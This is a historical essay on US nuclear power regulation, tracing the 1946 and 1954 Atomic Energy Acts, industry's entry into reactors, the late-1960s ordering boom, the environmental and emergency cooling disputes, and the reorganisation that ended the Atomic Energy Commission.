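A favourable section 7(b) report would not have helped the company much either. Even after the ninety days, section 7 barred licences for any activity that produced fissionable material as a by-product, apart from the research and government production allowed elsewhere in the Act. So the AEC could perhaps have licensed the ship reactor that Newman and Miller imagined, but it could not have licensed an ordinary civilian power station without a new Act.

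If it had gone ahead anyway, its managers would have risked five years in prison and a $10,000 fine for owning the plant or possessing the fuel without permission. The AEC could also have asked a court to stop the work before it began.

Research was the only real opening the Act left for private companies. Congress defined research and development broadly enough to include building and testing experimental models, and it told the AEC to distribute enough material for "widespread independent research". A company could therefore own a small reactor, run it on government fuel and learn from it. Any plutonium the reactor produced would belong to the AEC, which had to pay for it. But the reactor had to be small, and a utility cannot learn everything it needs to know about a power station from a small experiment.

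Companies learned about reactors by lending engineers to the government. In 1946 Westinghouse, General Electric and Allis-Chalmers sent young staff to Oak Ridge to work under the chemist Farrington Daniels on what would have been the world's first power reactor. The AEC cancelled the project in 1947, when it moved power-reactor work to Argonne, its laboratory near Chicago. Companies later made their own studies with the AEC's agreement. In May 1953 the AEC published reports by four industrial groups, which included the utilities Detroit Edison and Pacific Gas and Electric. All four thought a reactor could produce both electricity and plutonium, and that selling the plutonium would reduce the cost of the power. None thought a reactor built in the near future could cover its costs by selling electricity alone, and the government was the only lawful buyer for the plutonium.

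Given these studies, the 1946 Act is unlikely to have killed a business that was ready to start. Six years later, with better technology and access to secret data, interested firms still could not find a way to make a plant profitable. The Act may have contributed to that, since engineers outside the programme could not see most of its results. AIP mentions complaints that the AEC had buried useful information in its classified files. We can only guess how much sooner a freer industry would have reached economical power, but the Act did not deprive the company of 1947 of a profitable plant.

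### Licences for smaller things

The AEC did regulate outsiders before 1954, though for activities far more limited than running a power station. It licensed dealings in uranium and thorium and could demand reports from anyone who refined, shipped or stored them. Congress forbade it to ask for reports that would discourage prospectors, because the country was short of uranium.

The AEC also supplied hospitals, laboratories and manufacturers with radioactive isotopes, which were by-products of its reactors. Strictly this was distribution, but it worked much like licensing. Applicants had to explain the intended use and have the equipment to handle the material safely. If they broke the safety rules or used the isotopes for another purpose, the AEC had to take them back. Researchers and doctors had priority over industry. The commissioners were dealing with foreign requests for isotopes as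 early as 1947, according to *Atomic Shield*, the AEC's official history of the period (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972).

Compulsory patent licences, by contrast, probably did little for private firms. Only the AEC and section 7 licensees could use a patent that the AEC had declared to be in the public interest, and without a section 7(b) report there were no such licensees.

The isotope work gave the AEC some practice in checking users and withdrawing material from careless ones. But the AEC owned the material, supplied it in fairly small amounts, and could refuse to deliver more. Judging whether a utility's reactor was safe enough to build near a city was a very different task, and nothing in the 1946 system prepared the AEC for an applicant that had already spent millions on a site and a design.

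### Companies without a product

In 1946 the United States had no commercial atomic industry, meaning firms that owned plants, sold something and had investors. This is commonly given as the reason Congress could control atomic energy so completely. But the country did have a large industry in the sense of firms that knew how to do the work.

General Electric took over from DuPont at Hanford in 1946 and ran three big reactors there, along with the chemical plants that extracted the plutonium. Union Carbide ran the main enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, which turned uranium into a gas and forced it through porous barriers. Molecules containing uranium-235 were slightly lighter and passed through a little more often, so the gas on the far side was a little richer in them. One barrier made almost no difference, so the plant repeated the step hundreds of times. Few organisations could have operated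 such a plant, and the government had not trained its own workforce to do it.

In theory, the AEC could have used public employees, since Congress had not told it to keep the contractors. But Mazuzan and Walker conclude that the agency had "no workable alternatives", because replacing the contractors' scientists, engineers and technicians would have caused long delays in the weapons programme. They add that none of the commissioners felt strongly that the government should run the plants itself, even in the long term. The contractor system also let the AEC manage a huge enterprise with a small administrative staff, and it suited Lilienthal, who believed in delegating.

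The AEC still controlled the companies closely. Under section 4, a contractor producing fissionable material had to accept frequent inspections, report on its work, follow the AEC's safety and security rules, and get permission before subcontracting any of the work. These terms resemble regulation, but the AEC set them as the plants' owner and the contractors' customer. A contractor did not own the plant and was spending public money, so it had less reason to resist an expensive precaution than a utility would have later.

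The arrangement probably made the monopoly easier for big business to accept. General Electric and Union Carbide lost nothing in August 1946, because they kept their contracts and went on gaining experience that their competitors could not get. That experience was valuable enough to cause resentment. When the AEC proposed private ownership in 1953, Representative Chet Holifield of California complained that its existing contractors would be the main beneficiaries, if not the only ones.

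### Why Congress accepted a monopoly

Some of the Act's strongest supporters were conservatives who had spent their careers fighting big government. Mazuzan and Walker find this ironic and attribute it to the Manhattan Project and the Cold War. The government had built the enterprise in secret to make a weapon, and as relations with the Soviet Union got worse, few politicians wanted to reduce government control. Truman told McMahon that the drawbacks of a government monopoly were small compared with the danger of letting anyone else own or make bomb material. Scientists kept telling McMahon's committee that there was no atomic secret to guard. The senators had agreed from the start that the country should keep its secret, and they argued for five months about who should guard it, according to Time's *The Congress*.

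Fear of the bomb led Congress to seek control, and the government's existing ownership did much to make that control easy to get. The Army already had the plants, the material and the contracts, and Congress moved them to another part of the government. If a private laboratory owned fissionable material, the AEC had to pay for it, and an owner who thought the price too low could take half the money and sue for the rest.

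The early date also made it easier for Congress to set aside the dispute over public and private electricity. Herbert Marks, a former general counsel of the AEC, describes in *Public Power and Atomic Power Development* how bitterly Americans had quarrelled over this since the 1930s. Federal dams and cheap public loans had raised the share of electricity that came from public systems and cooperatives from about 5 per cent in 1932 to nearly 20 per cent by 1954, and private utilities had fought the expansion in Congress and in the courts. A law that reserved atomic power for the government could easily have become part of the same dispute. Some people raised the issue in 1946, but economical atomic power was so distant that legislators could put it aside and deal with the bomb. In Marks's view, they continued the public monopoly reluctantly, for safety and security, and had no settled wish to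 keep private utilities out. When Congress returned to the subject in 1954, the utilities wanted reactors, and the old quarrel took up much of the debate.

Patents are the best test of how much the lack of owners mattered, because inventors did have property in this field and could imagine having more. Newman and Miller say that no other part of the Act caused such a bitter fight. A former assistant patent commissioner told a House committee that the patent section came straight from the constitution of the Soviet Union, although a committee of eleven senators had drafted it and the full Senate had adopted it unanimously. The compulsory licences drew the fiercest attacks, some of which Newman and Miller thought close to hysteria, even though Britain had had a similar rule since 1883.

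For a time, the House even put property ahead of secrecy. It replaced the Senate's patent section with one that provided no way to keep atomic inventions secret, even though an ordinary patent has to describe the invention clearly enough for a skilled reader to copy it. Yet the House also voted for the death penalty for people who gave away restricted data.

The government took patents seriously enough to apply for them on the atomic bomb itself. Captain Robert Lavender, its wartime patent adviser, had already told McMahon's committee about the applications, which he said were in separate safes at the Patent Office. When McMahon asked why anyone would need to patent the bomb, Lavender explained that other inventors would rush to file once it had exploded, and the government wanted to file first.

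The Senate got its patent section back in the final conference. Senator Eugene Millikin, a Colorado Republican, defended it for ninety minutes. Atomic Insights' *How did an oil shale investor hamstring his atomic energy competition*, a blog post hostile to Millikin, quotes Byron Miller's admiring account of the speech. Millikin had studied the House's objections and decided that only the Senate version would protect both the secrets and the public, which had paid for the whole field. He could make that argument because, according to testimony before McMahon's committee, the inventors had assigned all the principal wartime inventions to the government. Owners of other patents that the Act cancelled could claim compensation from a board inside the AEC and appeal to a federal court if they thought the award too small.

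## Whether early control lasted once companies wanted reactors

Congress ended the government's atomic monopoly in August 1954, eight years after creating it and three years before any company had a licence to run its own power reactor. A few companies had pushed for the change, but the first prominent attack on the 1946 Act came from the man who had spent three years administering it. When Congress let companies own reactors, most of them hesitated.

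### The campaign against the monopoly

David Lilienthal, the AEC's first chairman, told a business audience in Detroit in October 1947 that atomic power was far off and that secrecy kept private firms from starting on it. He still set up an advisory group under James Parker, the president of Detroit Edison, and let its members look through secret work for commercial possibilities. After a year they asked the AEC to declassify more and talk to industry more. Mazuzan and Walker suspect that the group mattered mainly because it let some influential executives learn what the AEC was doing. A second committee, under the New York power executive Philip Sporn, gained access to secret reactor data in August 1949. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb the same month, and weapons work again took priority over civilian reactors.

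Lilienthal resigned in February 1950. In June he complained in *Collier's* magazine that "no Soviet industrial monopoly is more completely owned by the state" than the American atomic energy industry. He blamed the 1946 Act and called for its repeal.

At about the same time, his friend Charles Thomas, of the Monsanto Chemical Company, offered to design, build and run reactors at Monsanto's expense to make both electricity and plutonium. The AEC badly needed plutonium for weapons, and Thomas expected the government's payments for it to cover the extra cost of nuclear electricity. Detroit Edison and Dow Chemical made a similar proposal that autumn. The first companies to ask for reactors were therefore asking, in part, to become military suppliers with the government as their only customer, which posed little challenge to government control.

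The AEC replied in January 1951 with the Industrial Participation Program, which allowed companies to study reactors but not to build them. Their engineers received security clearances, surveyed the AEC's data and wrote a report on whether a particular design was feasible. If the design looked promising, the AEC would consider paying for its development. Commonwealth Edison of Chicago applied at once, and so did the engineering firm Bechtel with Pacific Gas and Electric. The number of study groups rose to eight and then, by early 1954, to twelve, according to *Part IV*, the reactor chapter of a declassified AEC progress report.

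The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had paid little attention to commercial power before 1952, when its staff compiled a 400-page volume on the subject. The new Eisenhower administration moved faster. *Power from the Atom*, a press report of April 1953, said that the AEC was preparing, with the approval of the President and the National Security Council, to ask Congress to end the government monopoly. The committee did not open public hearings until June.

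More than fifty witnesses appeared over the following month. They generally agreed that atomic power would matter to the economy, and most said that companies could not develop it without government help, especially with research and investment. Officials disagreed about how much help to give. AEC staff had drafted a policy in which the government would develop atomic power and private firms would assist, while Eisenhower's advisers wanted those roles reversed. Gordon Dean, the AEC's outgoing chairman, offered the committee a compromise that left open who would pay.

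The United States had no urgent need for nuclear electricity. In 1952 a presidential commission under William Paley warned that world shortages of fossil fuels might become serious as early as 1975, which was more than twenty years away. The urgency came from foreign competition, because Britain was making progress and the Soviet Union might get ahead. In October 1953 Commissioner Thomas Murray spoke of a "nuclear power race" and predicted that countries short of energy would drift towards the Soviet side if the Soviet Union won it. Walker concludes that the 1954 Act was motivated partly by long-range energy forecasts but more by the wish to keep America's scientific lead and prestige.

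The government could have competed in this race without letting companies own reactors. Murray announced in a Chicago speech, Time reported, that the AEC would build a full-scale power reactor. For this plant, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, the AEC adapted the Navy's submarine reactor and hired Westinghouse as the designer. The AEC owned the reactor and sold the steam to the Duquesne Light Company, which owned the turbine and sold the electricity. All of this was legal under the 1946 Act. But Eisenhower wanted more than a few such projects, and he told Congress in February 1954 that private industry would make the most progress at the least public cost.

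### What Congress gave up and what it kept

The AEC sent the Joint Committee two draft bills that month. The committee's chairman, Sterling Cole, refused to introduce them because he thought they gave the President almost unlimited authority, so the committee wrote its own. Its counsel, George Norris Jr., took the licensing provisions almost word for word from the Communications Act of 1934, the law on broadcasting.

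Radio was a sensible model in some ways. A broadcaster uses a frequency without owning it, needs a permit before building a transmitter and a licence before going on air, and cannot transfer the licence without official consent. Norris's bill treated reactor owners much the same way, with government fuel in place of the frequency. But a faulty transmitter mostly interferes with other people's reception, and broadcasting law gave no standard for how safe a reactor should be.

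The new Act let private firms own reactors, including those that made plutonium, if the AEC licensed them. Congress also kept the AEC out of the electricity business, except for selling power that its own research and production plants happened to generate.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 loosened secrecy only in part. The AEC had to keep reviewing restricted data and release whatever it could without undue risk, but the category still included data on using nuclear material to produce energy. Companies that wanted the unreleased data needed clearances for their staff. The AEC's Civilian Application Program, which opened in early 1956, gave them a regular way to get restricted data for peaceful projects. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Eisenhower's Atomic Power for Peace III*, firms had no way to get it before then, but the study groups had already been reading such data for five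 years. Part of the Act had little to do with companies. In *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, Eisenhower (1954) listed sharing military information with allies first among the things the law would do.

The government kept title to all special nuclear material, including plutonium made in private reactors. The AEC had to pay reactor owners a "fair price" for making it and could guarantee that price for up to seven years. If Congress declared war or a national emergency, the AEC could suspend licences, take back the fuel or order plants to run. It could also repossess the fuel of any company whose licence it revoked. In cases of extreme importance to security or public safety, it could enter and operate that company's plant without waiting for the usual legal procedure, though it had to compensate the owner.

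One of the main disputes over the bill was who should own the reactor fuel. The AEC thought it impractical for the government to own the fuel in somebody else's reactor, and industry generally agreed. Alfred Iddles, president of the equipment maker Babcock and Wilcox, warned that government ownership and parts of the licensing scheme would deter investors. The Joint Committee insisted on government ownership because its members believed Congress would never let private owners hold enough material for a bomb. The resulting rule was stricter than either the industry or its future regulator wanted, and it lasted ten years, until Congress allowed private ownership of nuclear fuel in 1964.

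### Two kinds of licence

A power company could in principle get either of two licences. Section 103 covered commercial reactors, but the AEC could issue such a licence only after finding that the type of reactor was of "practical value". The AEC and the Joint Committee took this to mean that the type could compete on cost with other sources of energy, and no reactor could. The AEC therefore licensed early power stations, even a large plant that sold electricity to Chicago, as development projects under section 104. That section covered medical and research reactors and those meant to demonstrate practical value.

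For demonstration reactors, section 104 required the AEC to impose only "the minimum amount of such regulations" that would let it meet its obligations on security and public health and safety. The AEC could still demand a thick steel dome if it thought safety required one. But nobody had defined adequate safety, so the statute gave more support to officials who worried about asking too much than to those who worried about asking too little, who could cite only its general language about protecting the public.

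The choice of section also removed several safeguards against private monopoly. Before issuing a commercial licence under section 103, the AEC had to ask the Attorney General whether it would conflict with the antitrust laws, and it had to notify nearby public and cooperative utilities. If applicants were competing for a limited opportunity, it had to give public and cooperative bodies preference. None of these duties applied to licences under section 104. Ordinary antitrust law still applied, but some legislators had feared that private utilities would take over atomic power, and the safeguards against this did not cover the first plants. Congress did not drop the test of practical value until 1970.

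### Patents and the head start

General Electric, Westinghouse and a few other contractors knew far more about reactors than anyone outside the programme. The Joint Committee's bill nonetheless abolished the old patent restrictions without replacing them. The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, with Eisenhower's support, asked for a period of compulsory licensing so that the contractors could not shut everyone else out. Congress agreed to five years, after an argument that lasted into the final House-Senate conference.

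Suppose General Electric patented a better fuel rod and refused to let a rival use it. If the rival held or had applied for an AEC licence, it could ask the AEC for the right to use the invention, and the AEC had to hold a hearing within sixty days. To grant the request, the AEC had to find that the invention was of primary importance both in the field and to the rival's work, that this work served the purposes of the Act, and that the rival could not get reasonable terms from General Electric. If the AEC granted it, General Electric received a royalty but could not stop the rival from using the invention.

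The statute applied the rule to any sufficiently important nuclear patent that the inventor applied for before 1 September 1959. Mazuzan and Walker describe the rule more narrowly, as applying to patents developed under government contracts. Inventions made under AEC contracts already belonged to the AEC unless it waived its claim.

Patents were only part of the contractors' advantage. Rivals could pay a royalty to use a patented fuel rod design, but they still lacked the contractors' years of experience with running reactors. Westinghouse designed Shippingport and the Yankee plant in Massachusetts, and General Electric designed the large Dresden plant in Illinois. Even with compulsory licensing, the old contractors led the industry, though we cannot tell how much more concentrated it would have become otherwise.

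### Very little about safety

Congress spent the summer of 1954 arguing about patents, who should own the fuel and whether private companies should produce atomic power. The Act refers repeatedly to the "health and safety of the public" but leaves the standards to the AEC. Mazuzan and Walker found little discussion in the legislative history of what the dangers were. The House and Senate reports said that in 1946 there had been "little experience" of the health hazards of atomic plants, but that by 1954 it was evident that wider participation in atomic power need not endanger the public. This confidence was based on experience with the government's own reactors, many of them on remote sites.

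The licensing of reactor operators was an exception. Strauss told the Joint Committee in May 1954 that the AEC should license the plant and leave its managers responsible for the operators. Representative Carl Hinshaw and Senator John Bricker, both Republicans, insisted that the AEC examine and license the operators too. Bricker said that "pulling the wrong lever" might concern the whole community. Strauss replied, "Very well, sir." When the AEC consulted industry groups in March 1955, they all agreed with his original position, and Strauss considered asking Congress to repeal the requirement. Harold Price, the lawyer in charge of the new regulations, talked him out of it. At the time, the rule affected four people in the country, the operators of a university reactor in North Carolina.

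### The company of 1947 tries again in 1956

Electrical companies could not lawfully build nuclear power stations in 1947, but in 1956 they could apply for licences to do so. The AEC's reactor licensing rules date from 19 January 1956, according to the source note reprinted by CustomsMobile, a website that carries federal regulations.

| What the company needs | In 1947 | In 1956 |
|---|---|---|
| Enriched fuel | Research quantities only | A licence to hold government fuel, with supplies allocated for the life of the plant |
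| Design data | Closed to outsiders | Declassified data, and some restricted data for cleared staff |
| A power reactor | Only the AEC could own one | The company can own one under a section 104 licence |
| A buyer for its plutonium | The AEC, for the little a research reactor might make | The AEC, at a fair price |
| Operators | No federal licence | Each must pass a test and a medical examination |
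| Electricity to sell | Spare energy from AEC plants | Its own output |

The company started with long, informal meetings at the AEC, where the staff told it which technical problems to solve before applying and passed on the latest results from government laboratories. In its formal application, the company had to show that it had the money and skill to build the plant, because members of the Joint Committee feared that a company short of funds might cut corners. It also had to submit a hazards report describing the reactor and the site, including the local population, water, weather and earthquake risk. The report listed the accidents the company's engineers could foresee, explained how the design would prevent them, and estimated how much radioactive material might escape if one happened anyway.

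Different parts of the AEC then checked the company's finances, its competence and request for fuel, and whether government plants could reprocess the used fuel. After the staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had each done a safety review, the commissioners would probably grant a conditional permit. Before the company could load fuel, it had to update the hazards report and go through both safety reviews again.

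The company's neighbours would have found this hard to follow, because the AEC met applicants in private and treated the safety reviews as internal documents. People with an interest in the case could demand a hearing, but they knew so little beforehand that in practice they could object only after the AEC had issued the permit.

By 1956 the law no longer blocked the company. But the plant would still lose money, and its owners could not buy enough insurance against a major accident. Congress filled the insurance gap in 1957.

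### Few volunteers

Detroit Edison's president, Walker Cisler, told Congress in 1954 that industry was eager to take part using its own funds. A few months later the AEC saw so little immediate interest that it set up the Power Demonstration Reactor Program to recruit companies. Congress had forbidden the AEC to spend money on building or operating licensed reactors except through research arrangements, so it helped by doing research and waiving fuel charges. It also paid fixed sums for the companies' own research and could share the results with everyone else in the field. If a project overran its budget, the owner paid.

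Four proposals arrived by the first deadline, in April 1955. The AEC scored them on their likely contribution to competitive nuclear power, their cost to the government, the financial risk the company would take, the company's competence, and its assurances that it would not abandon the project. Safety was not one of the five criteria and came up later, in licensing.

A group led by Commonwealth Edison withdrew its request for aid and built Dresden privately. Yankee Atomic Electric signed a contract in June 1956 and had its plant running in 1960. A group led by Detroit Edison agreed to build a fast breeder, a reactor designed to make more fissionable material than it uses. The fourth applicant, a public utility in Nebraska, could not take on the financial risk, so the AEC agreed to own the reactor. Outside the programme, Consolidated Edison of New York paid for its own plant at Indian Point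 because its managers disliked government interference.

Small utilities complained that they could not afford these terms, so in September 1955 the AEC offered to finance and own small reactors for them. Six municipal or cooperative utilities and the University of Florida responded. The AEC found four of their proposals worth pursuing, but more than a year later it had no agreements, because the utilities still would not accept the risk. It then changed the rules so that it could deal directly with manufacturers, and two of the projects went ahead, at Elk River in Minnesota and Piqua in Ohio. Three years after Congress ended the monopoly, the AEC was again agreeing to own civilian reactors, this time because the utilities wanted it to.

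Democrats on the Joint Committee thought this was too slow. In 1956 Representative Chet Holifield and Senator Albert Gore proposed that the AEC itself build six pilot plants of different designs. Congress narrowly rejected the bill, Walker reports, but the threat of a government programme put heavy pressure on the AEC to show that private development was working.

### Collapse, or terms of entry?

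One could read these years as the collapse of early control. Companies asked for reactors in 1950, and by 1954 they could own them. The AEC showed its draft rules to industry before publishing them and gave way on some important points. Price's first draft on nuclear fuel, early in 1955, told companies to keep double-entry accounts, measure every shipment and take regular inventories. Two commissioners thought this too strict, and the next draft dropped these requirements, though the AEC reserved the right to add requirements later. Price argued that companies would guard the material because they would have to pay for any they lost, telling the commissioners that "banks know how to protect gold." Strauss worried that an enemy could secretly collect enough for a bomb. When Kenneth Nichols, the general manager, mentioned the criminal penalties, Strauss replied that an enemy would hardly care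 about breaking American law. But Nichols also warned against interfering with private business, and the rule passed as written.

This is poor regulation of bomb material by almost any standard. It also suggests that keeping a legal power is less useful than it appears if the agency is reluctant to use it.

The other reading is that the government let companies in on its own terms. Companies needed its permission, fuel and secret data, and most also needed its money. They could own reactors but not the fuel, and they had to share their most valuable patents. Not all of them resisted supervision. Francis McCune of General Electric told Congress that atomic energy would inevitably be among the most heavily regulated American industries, and he asked mainly for clear rules.

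The evidence up to 1956 better supports the second reading of how companies entered the field. The government started much of the campaign itself, and an industry that had to be coaxed into building a handful of plants could not dictate the law. But its reluctance gave it a different kind of influence, because the AEC wanted reactors quickly, could not compel anybody to build one, and faced critics in Congress who were tracking how many were built. A company could therefore get easier rules by declining to build, without having to threaten the AEC.

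Entry is also the easy part to control, since an applicant with no plant has little to lose from a refusal. These years are therefore weak evidence on whether the AEC could have made a utility carry out expensive changes after the concrete was poured.

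## Why Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission

In 1962 the AEC feared that utilities were losing interest in nuclear power. Only fourteen power reactors were running or under construction, and they were far from competing with coal. Five years later utilities were ordering plants faster than the AEC could review them. By 1971 the agency was losing arguments about safety and the environment in the press, in court and among its own scientists. Congress abolished it in 1974, and only one member of the House voted against the final bill.

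### The rush to order reactors

General Electric set off the boom in 1963 by offering to build the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed price of $66 million. The utility would only have to turn a key to start it, so the industry called such deals turnkey contracts. General Electric expected to lose money on the plant but hoped it would attract other customers. Westinghouse made similar offers, and the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars before they stopped, according to Walker.

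Utilities had other reasons to buy reactors besides low prices. They had begun to link their networks, so a company that built a bigger plant than it needed could sell the surplus power to its neighbours. Manufacturers promised that bigger reactors would make cheaper power. Coal plants were also being criticized for polluting the air, and a utility that bought a reactor instead could avoid the cost of cleaning up a coal plant's smoke.

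| Year | Reactors sold | Share of all generating capacity that utilities ordered |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 4 | 17% |
| 1966 | 20 | 36% |
| 1967 | 31 | 49% |
| 1968 | 17 | 47% |

The industry kept growing after this first peak. The number of plants licensed, under construction, under review, on order or publicly announced rose from 104 in the 1969 fiscal year to 247 in 1974, according to a Senate committee's report to Congress in June 1974.

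The reactors also grew much bigger. In the late 1960s manufacturers moved from designs of 500 megawatts to 800 and then 1,000, although nobody had run one larger than about 200. Engineers called this "design by extrapolation". By the time Oyster Creek started up in 1969, the AEC had issued construction permits for 38 larger units, 28 of them between 800 and 1,100 megawatts. Utilities had enlarged their coal plants in the same way and were beginning to regret it. One executive had hoped the new machines would run like the old ones, but said they didn't.

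Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent, while its licensing and inspection work grew by about 600 per cent, so each employee had more than four times as much work. The average construction permit review lengthened from about a year to more than eighteen months. Since the workload per person had grown far more than the review time, the staff probably spent less effort on each case, even though the cases were getting harder. Utilities also wanted to build closer to cities. The AEC informally refused sites inside cities but accepted some in the suburbs, where it had to rely less on distance and more on safety equipment.

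Utilities thought the reviews were too strict as well as too slow. One executive called the process "a modern day Spanish Inquisition" and complained that the AEC's experts had "no serious economic discipline".

The AEC was short of qualified reviewers, but its budget also favoured development over regulation. In the 1969 fiscal year it had $9 million for regulating nuclear power and $230 million for developing civilian reactors. Regulation's share of the combined budget rose from under 4 per cent to 14 per cent by 1974, but the Senate report still described the regulatory division as "weak and undernourished" compared with the development side.

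### Warm water and radiation

The first big environmental dispute was about heat. A power plant draws water from a river or lake to condense its steam and returns it about 6 to 11 degrees Celsius warmer, which can harm fish and encourage unpleasant plant growth. Nuclear plants discharged more waste heat into the water than coal plants because they used their steam less efficiently. Critics wanted the AEC to make utilities install cooling towers or ponds. The AEC replied that it had authority only over radiation, and the Justice Department and the federal courts agreed.

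The AEC also opposed bills that would have given it the authority, unless coal plants had to meet the same conditions. It feared that nuclear power would otherwise be less competitive. An agency without a duty to promote nuclear power would have had much less reason to worry about that. Utilities eventually decided that cooling towers cost less than lawsuits and delays, and by 1971 most new plants on inland waters were to have cooling systems. But the dispute had turned many environmentalists against the AEC, including some who had seen nuclear power as a cleaner alternative to coal.

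The argument about radiation was harder for outsiders to judge. Since 1961 the AEC had limited an individual's exposure from nuclear plants to 0.5 rem a year (the rem is a unit of radiation dose) and the average for large groups to 0.17 rem. It calculated how much radioactivity a plant could release by assuming that a person stood outdoors at the plant's boundary all day, every day of the year. Most plants stayed far below the limits, typically releasing less than 3 per cent of the permitted amount in liquids and less than 1 per cent in gases in 1968. In May 1969 Minnesota told the owner of a plant under construction to keep its releases to about 3 per cent of the federal limit, though the courts later ruled that states could not set their own limits.

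That autumn John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at the AEC-funded Livermore laboratory in California, estimated that if every American received the permitted population dose, there would be 17,000 additional cancers a year. They later raised the figure to 32,000. The AEC objected that they had extrapolated from much higher doses, and that the whole country could not receive the dose allowed at a plant's boundary. Most radiation specialists agreed with the AEC. But much of its defence concerned what plants actually released, and Gofman and Tamplin had estimated the harm the limit would allow. If plants already released so little, it was hard to explain why they needed such a generous limit.

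In June 1971 the AEC proposed new design objectives that would cut permissible releases about a hundredfold. Industry representatives and many radiation specialists protested, and critics doubted that the AEC would enforce the change. The AEC had defended the old limits for two years, and it got little credit for tightening them.

### Calvert Cliffs and Schlesinger's referee

The National Environmental Policy Act, which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their actions. The AEC took a narrow view of this duty. That December it proposed rules under which it would rely on other agencies' environmental assessments, discuss environmental questions at a licensing hearing only if a party raised them, and postpone all such reviews until March 1971. Its staff already had too many applications, and officials feared a "quantum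 leap" in the length of the licensing process. They were also convinced that nuclear plants did less damage than coal plants.

Environmentalists took the AEC to court over two reactors under construction at Calvert Cliffs, on the Maryland shore of Chesapeake Bay. On 23 July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's "crabbed interpretation" of the National Environmental Policy Act made "a mockery of the Act". The AEC itself would have to weigh environmental harm, whether or not anyone objected, and it could not exempt plants already under construction.

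Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman for ten years, resigned that month. His successor, James Schlesinger, came from Nixon's budget office and wanted to repair the agency's reputation with environmentalists. On 26 August the AEC announced that it would not appeal. Utilities with nearly finished plants were furious, and on 20 October Schlesinger answered them at an industry meeting in Bal Harbour, Florida.

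Schlesinger said the AEC had been right to promote and protect nuclear power while the industry was getting started. But the industry was now "rapidly approaching mature growth", he said, and should not expect the AEC "to fight the industry's political, social, and commercial battles". The agency's role was "primarily to perform as a referee serving the public interest".

No previous chairman had talked to the industry like this. But Schlesinger could not change the statute, which still required the AEC to encourage atomic energy. The agency was also still spending heavily on new reactors, and the next chairman could have gone back to the old policy.

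### The emergency cooling tests

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because the radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay. At first this heat is roughly 7 per cent of full power, or about 200 megawatts in a large plant. If a big pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the fuel can melt. The emergency core cooling system is a set of pumps, tanks and pipes that quickly forces new water into the reactor vessel to prevent this.

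In the first small reactors, the emergency cooling system was only one of several defences. Experts believed that even if the core melted, the containment building around the reactor would keep nearly all the radioactivity inside. Bigger reactors produced more decay heat, but manufacturers had not enlarged the containment buildings in proportion. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards raised the problem, and in 1967 a task force under William Ergen of Oak Ridge confirmed that a melted core might break through the containment. Public safety now depended heavily on emergency cooling, which engineers had hardly tested.

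Since the early 1960s, the AEC had been planning an experimental reactor in Idaho to study such accidents. Poor management, a design change and a shortage of money delayed the reactor, called the Loss-of-Fluid-Tests facility, or LOFT. The Advisory Committee and the regulatory staff complained, but the AEC diverted money from LOFT and other safety research to the fast breeder, which Seaborg called "a priority national goal".

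In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers at the Idaho site ran preliminary experiments for LOFT. They heated a simulated core electrically, let the cooling water escape through a break, and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure in the vessel blocked the new water, and about 90 per cent of it flowed out through the same break without reaching the core.

These results gave engineers reason to distrust the calculations they were using for real plants, because nobody had predicted the failure. They did not prove that commercial reactors were unsafe. The simulated core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and water flowed through the apparatus quite differently.

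The AEC tried to settle the matter quietly, keeping news of the tests from the public and even from the Joint Committee. Harold Price, its director of regulation, gave a task force a month to write a paper. Before the task force finished, the commissioners decided to publish interim rules, which Price announced on 19 June 1971. The rules in effect limited the heat a reactor could generate, so some utilities would have to run their plants at lower power. This was a real restriction, but the AEC's haste and secrecy made the rules look like an attempt to avoid a debate. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded two years earlier to protest against the misuse of technology, called them "operationally vague and meaningless".

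Scientists at the AEC's own laboratories used milder language but had some of the same doubts. They knew more about emergency cooling than almost anyone at headquarters, and they had watched the safety experiments fall behind as money went to the breeder reactor. The AEC unintentionally gave them a public platform when it decided to hold one national hearing on emergency cooling to avoid fighting over it at every plant's licensing hearing. The AEC's critics could cross-examine witnesses at the national hearing, and under questioning, specialists from Oak Ridge and Idaho testified that experiments had not adequately confirmed the computer models behind the rules.

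The hearing began in early 1972, took 135 days over a year and a half, and produced a transcript of more than 22,000 pages. In the final rule, the AEC lowered the maximum temperature allowed for the fuel's metal cladding in an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,200 Celsius) and limited how much of the cladding could oxidise. Hot zirconium cladding reacts with steam, which makes the cladding brittle and releases hydrogen and more heat. Walker calls the revisions small but important.

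The AEC may have been closer to the truth about the engineering than its critics. When LOFT ran its first accident tests with nuclear fuel in the late 1970s, the core stayed cooler than the models had predicted. But in 1971 the AEC had acted as though it already had that evidence.

The AEC made a similar mistake with nuclear waste. In 1970 it announced a permanent store in an abandoned salt mine at Lyons, Kansas, before it had thoroughly studied the geology. The state geologist and others challenged the site, and by 1972 their objections had proved sound. Contested licensing hearings were also becoming more common. Critics increasingly blamed these problems on the AEC's double duty to promote and regulate nuclear power, which one critic compared to "letting the fox guard the henhouse".

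### From a resources department to an energy agency

The bill that broke up the AEC started as part of a plan to reorganise the whole federal government. In March 1971 Nixon asked Congress to merge seven departments into four, including a Department of Natural Resources. The new department would have controlled policy and funding for the AEC's research, but the AEC would otherwise have stayed as it was and kept its regulators. Senators held hearings on the natural resources bill but did not pass it.

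By 1973 energy had become a much larger part of the plan. On 29 June Nixon proposed an independent development agency, ERDA, which would absorb most of the AEC and take over coal, solar and other research from elsewhere in the government. A separate Nuclear Energy Commission would handle licensing. In the same message he outlined a five-year, $10 billion programme of energy research.

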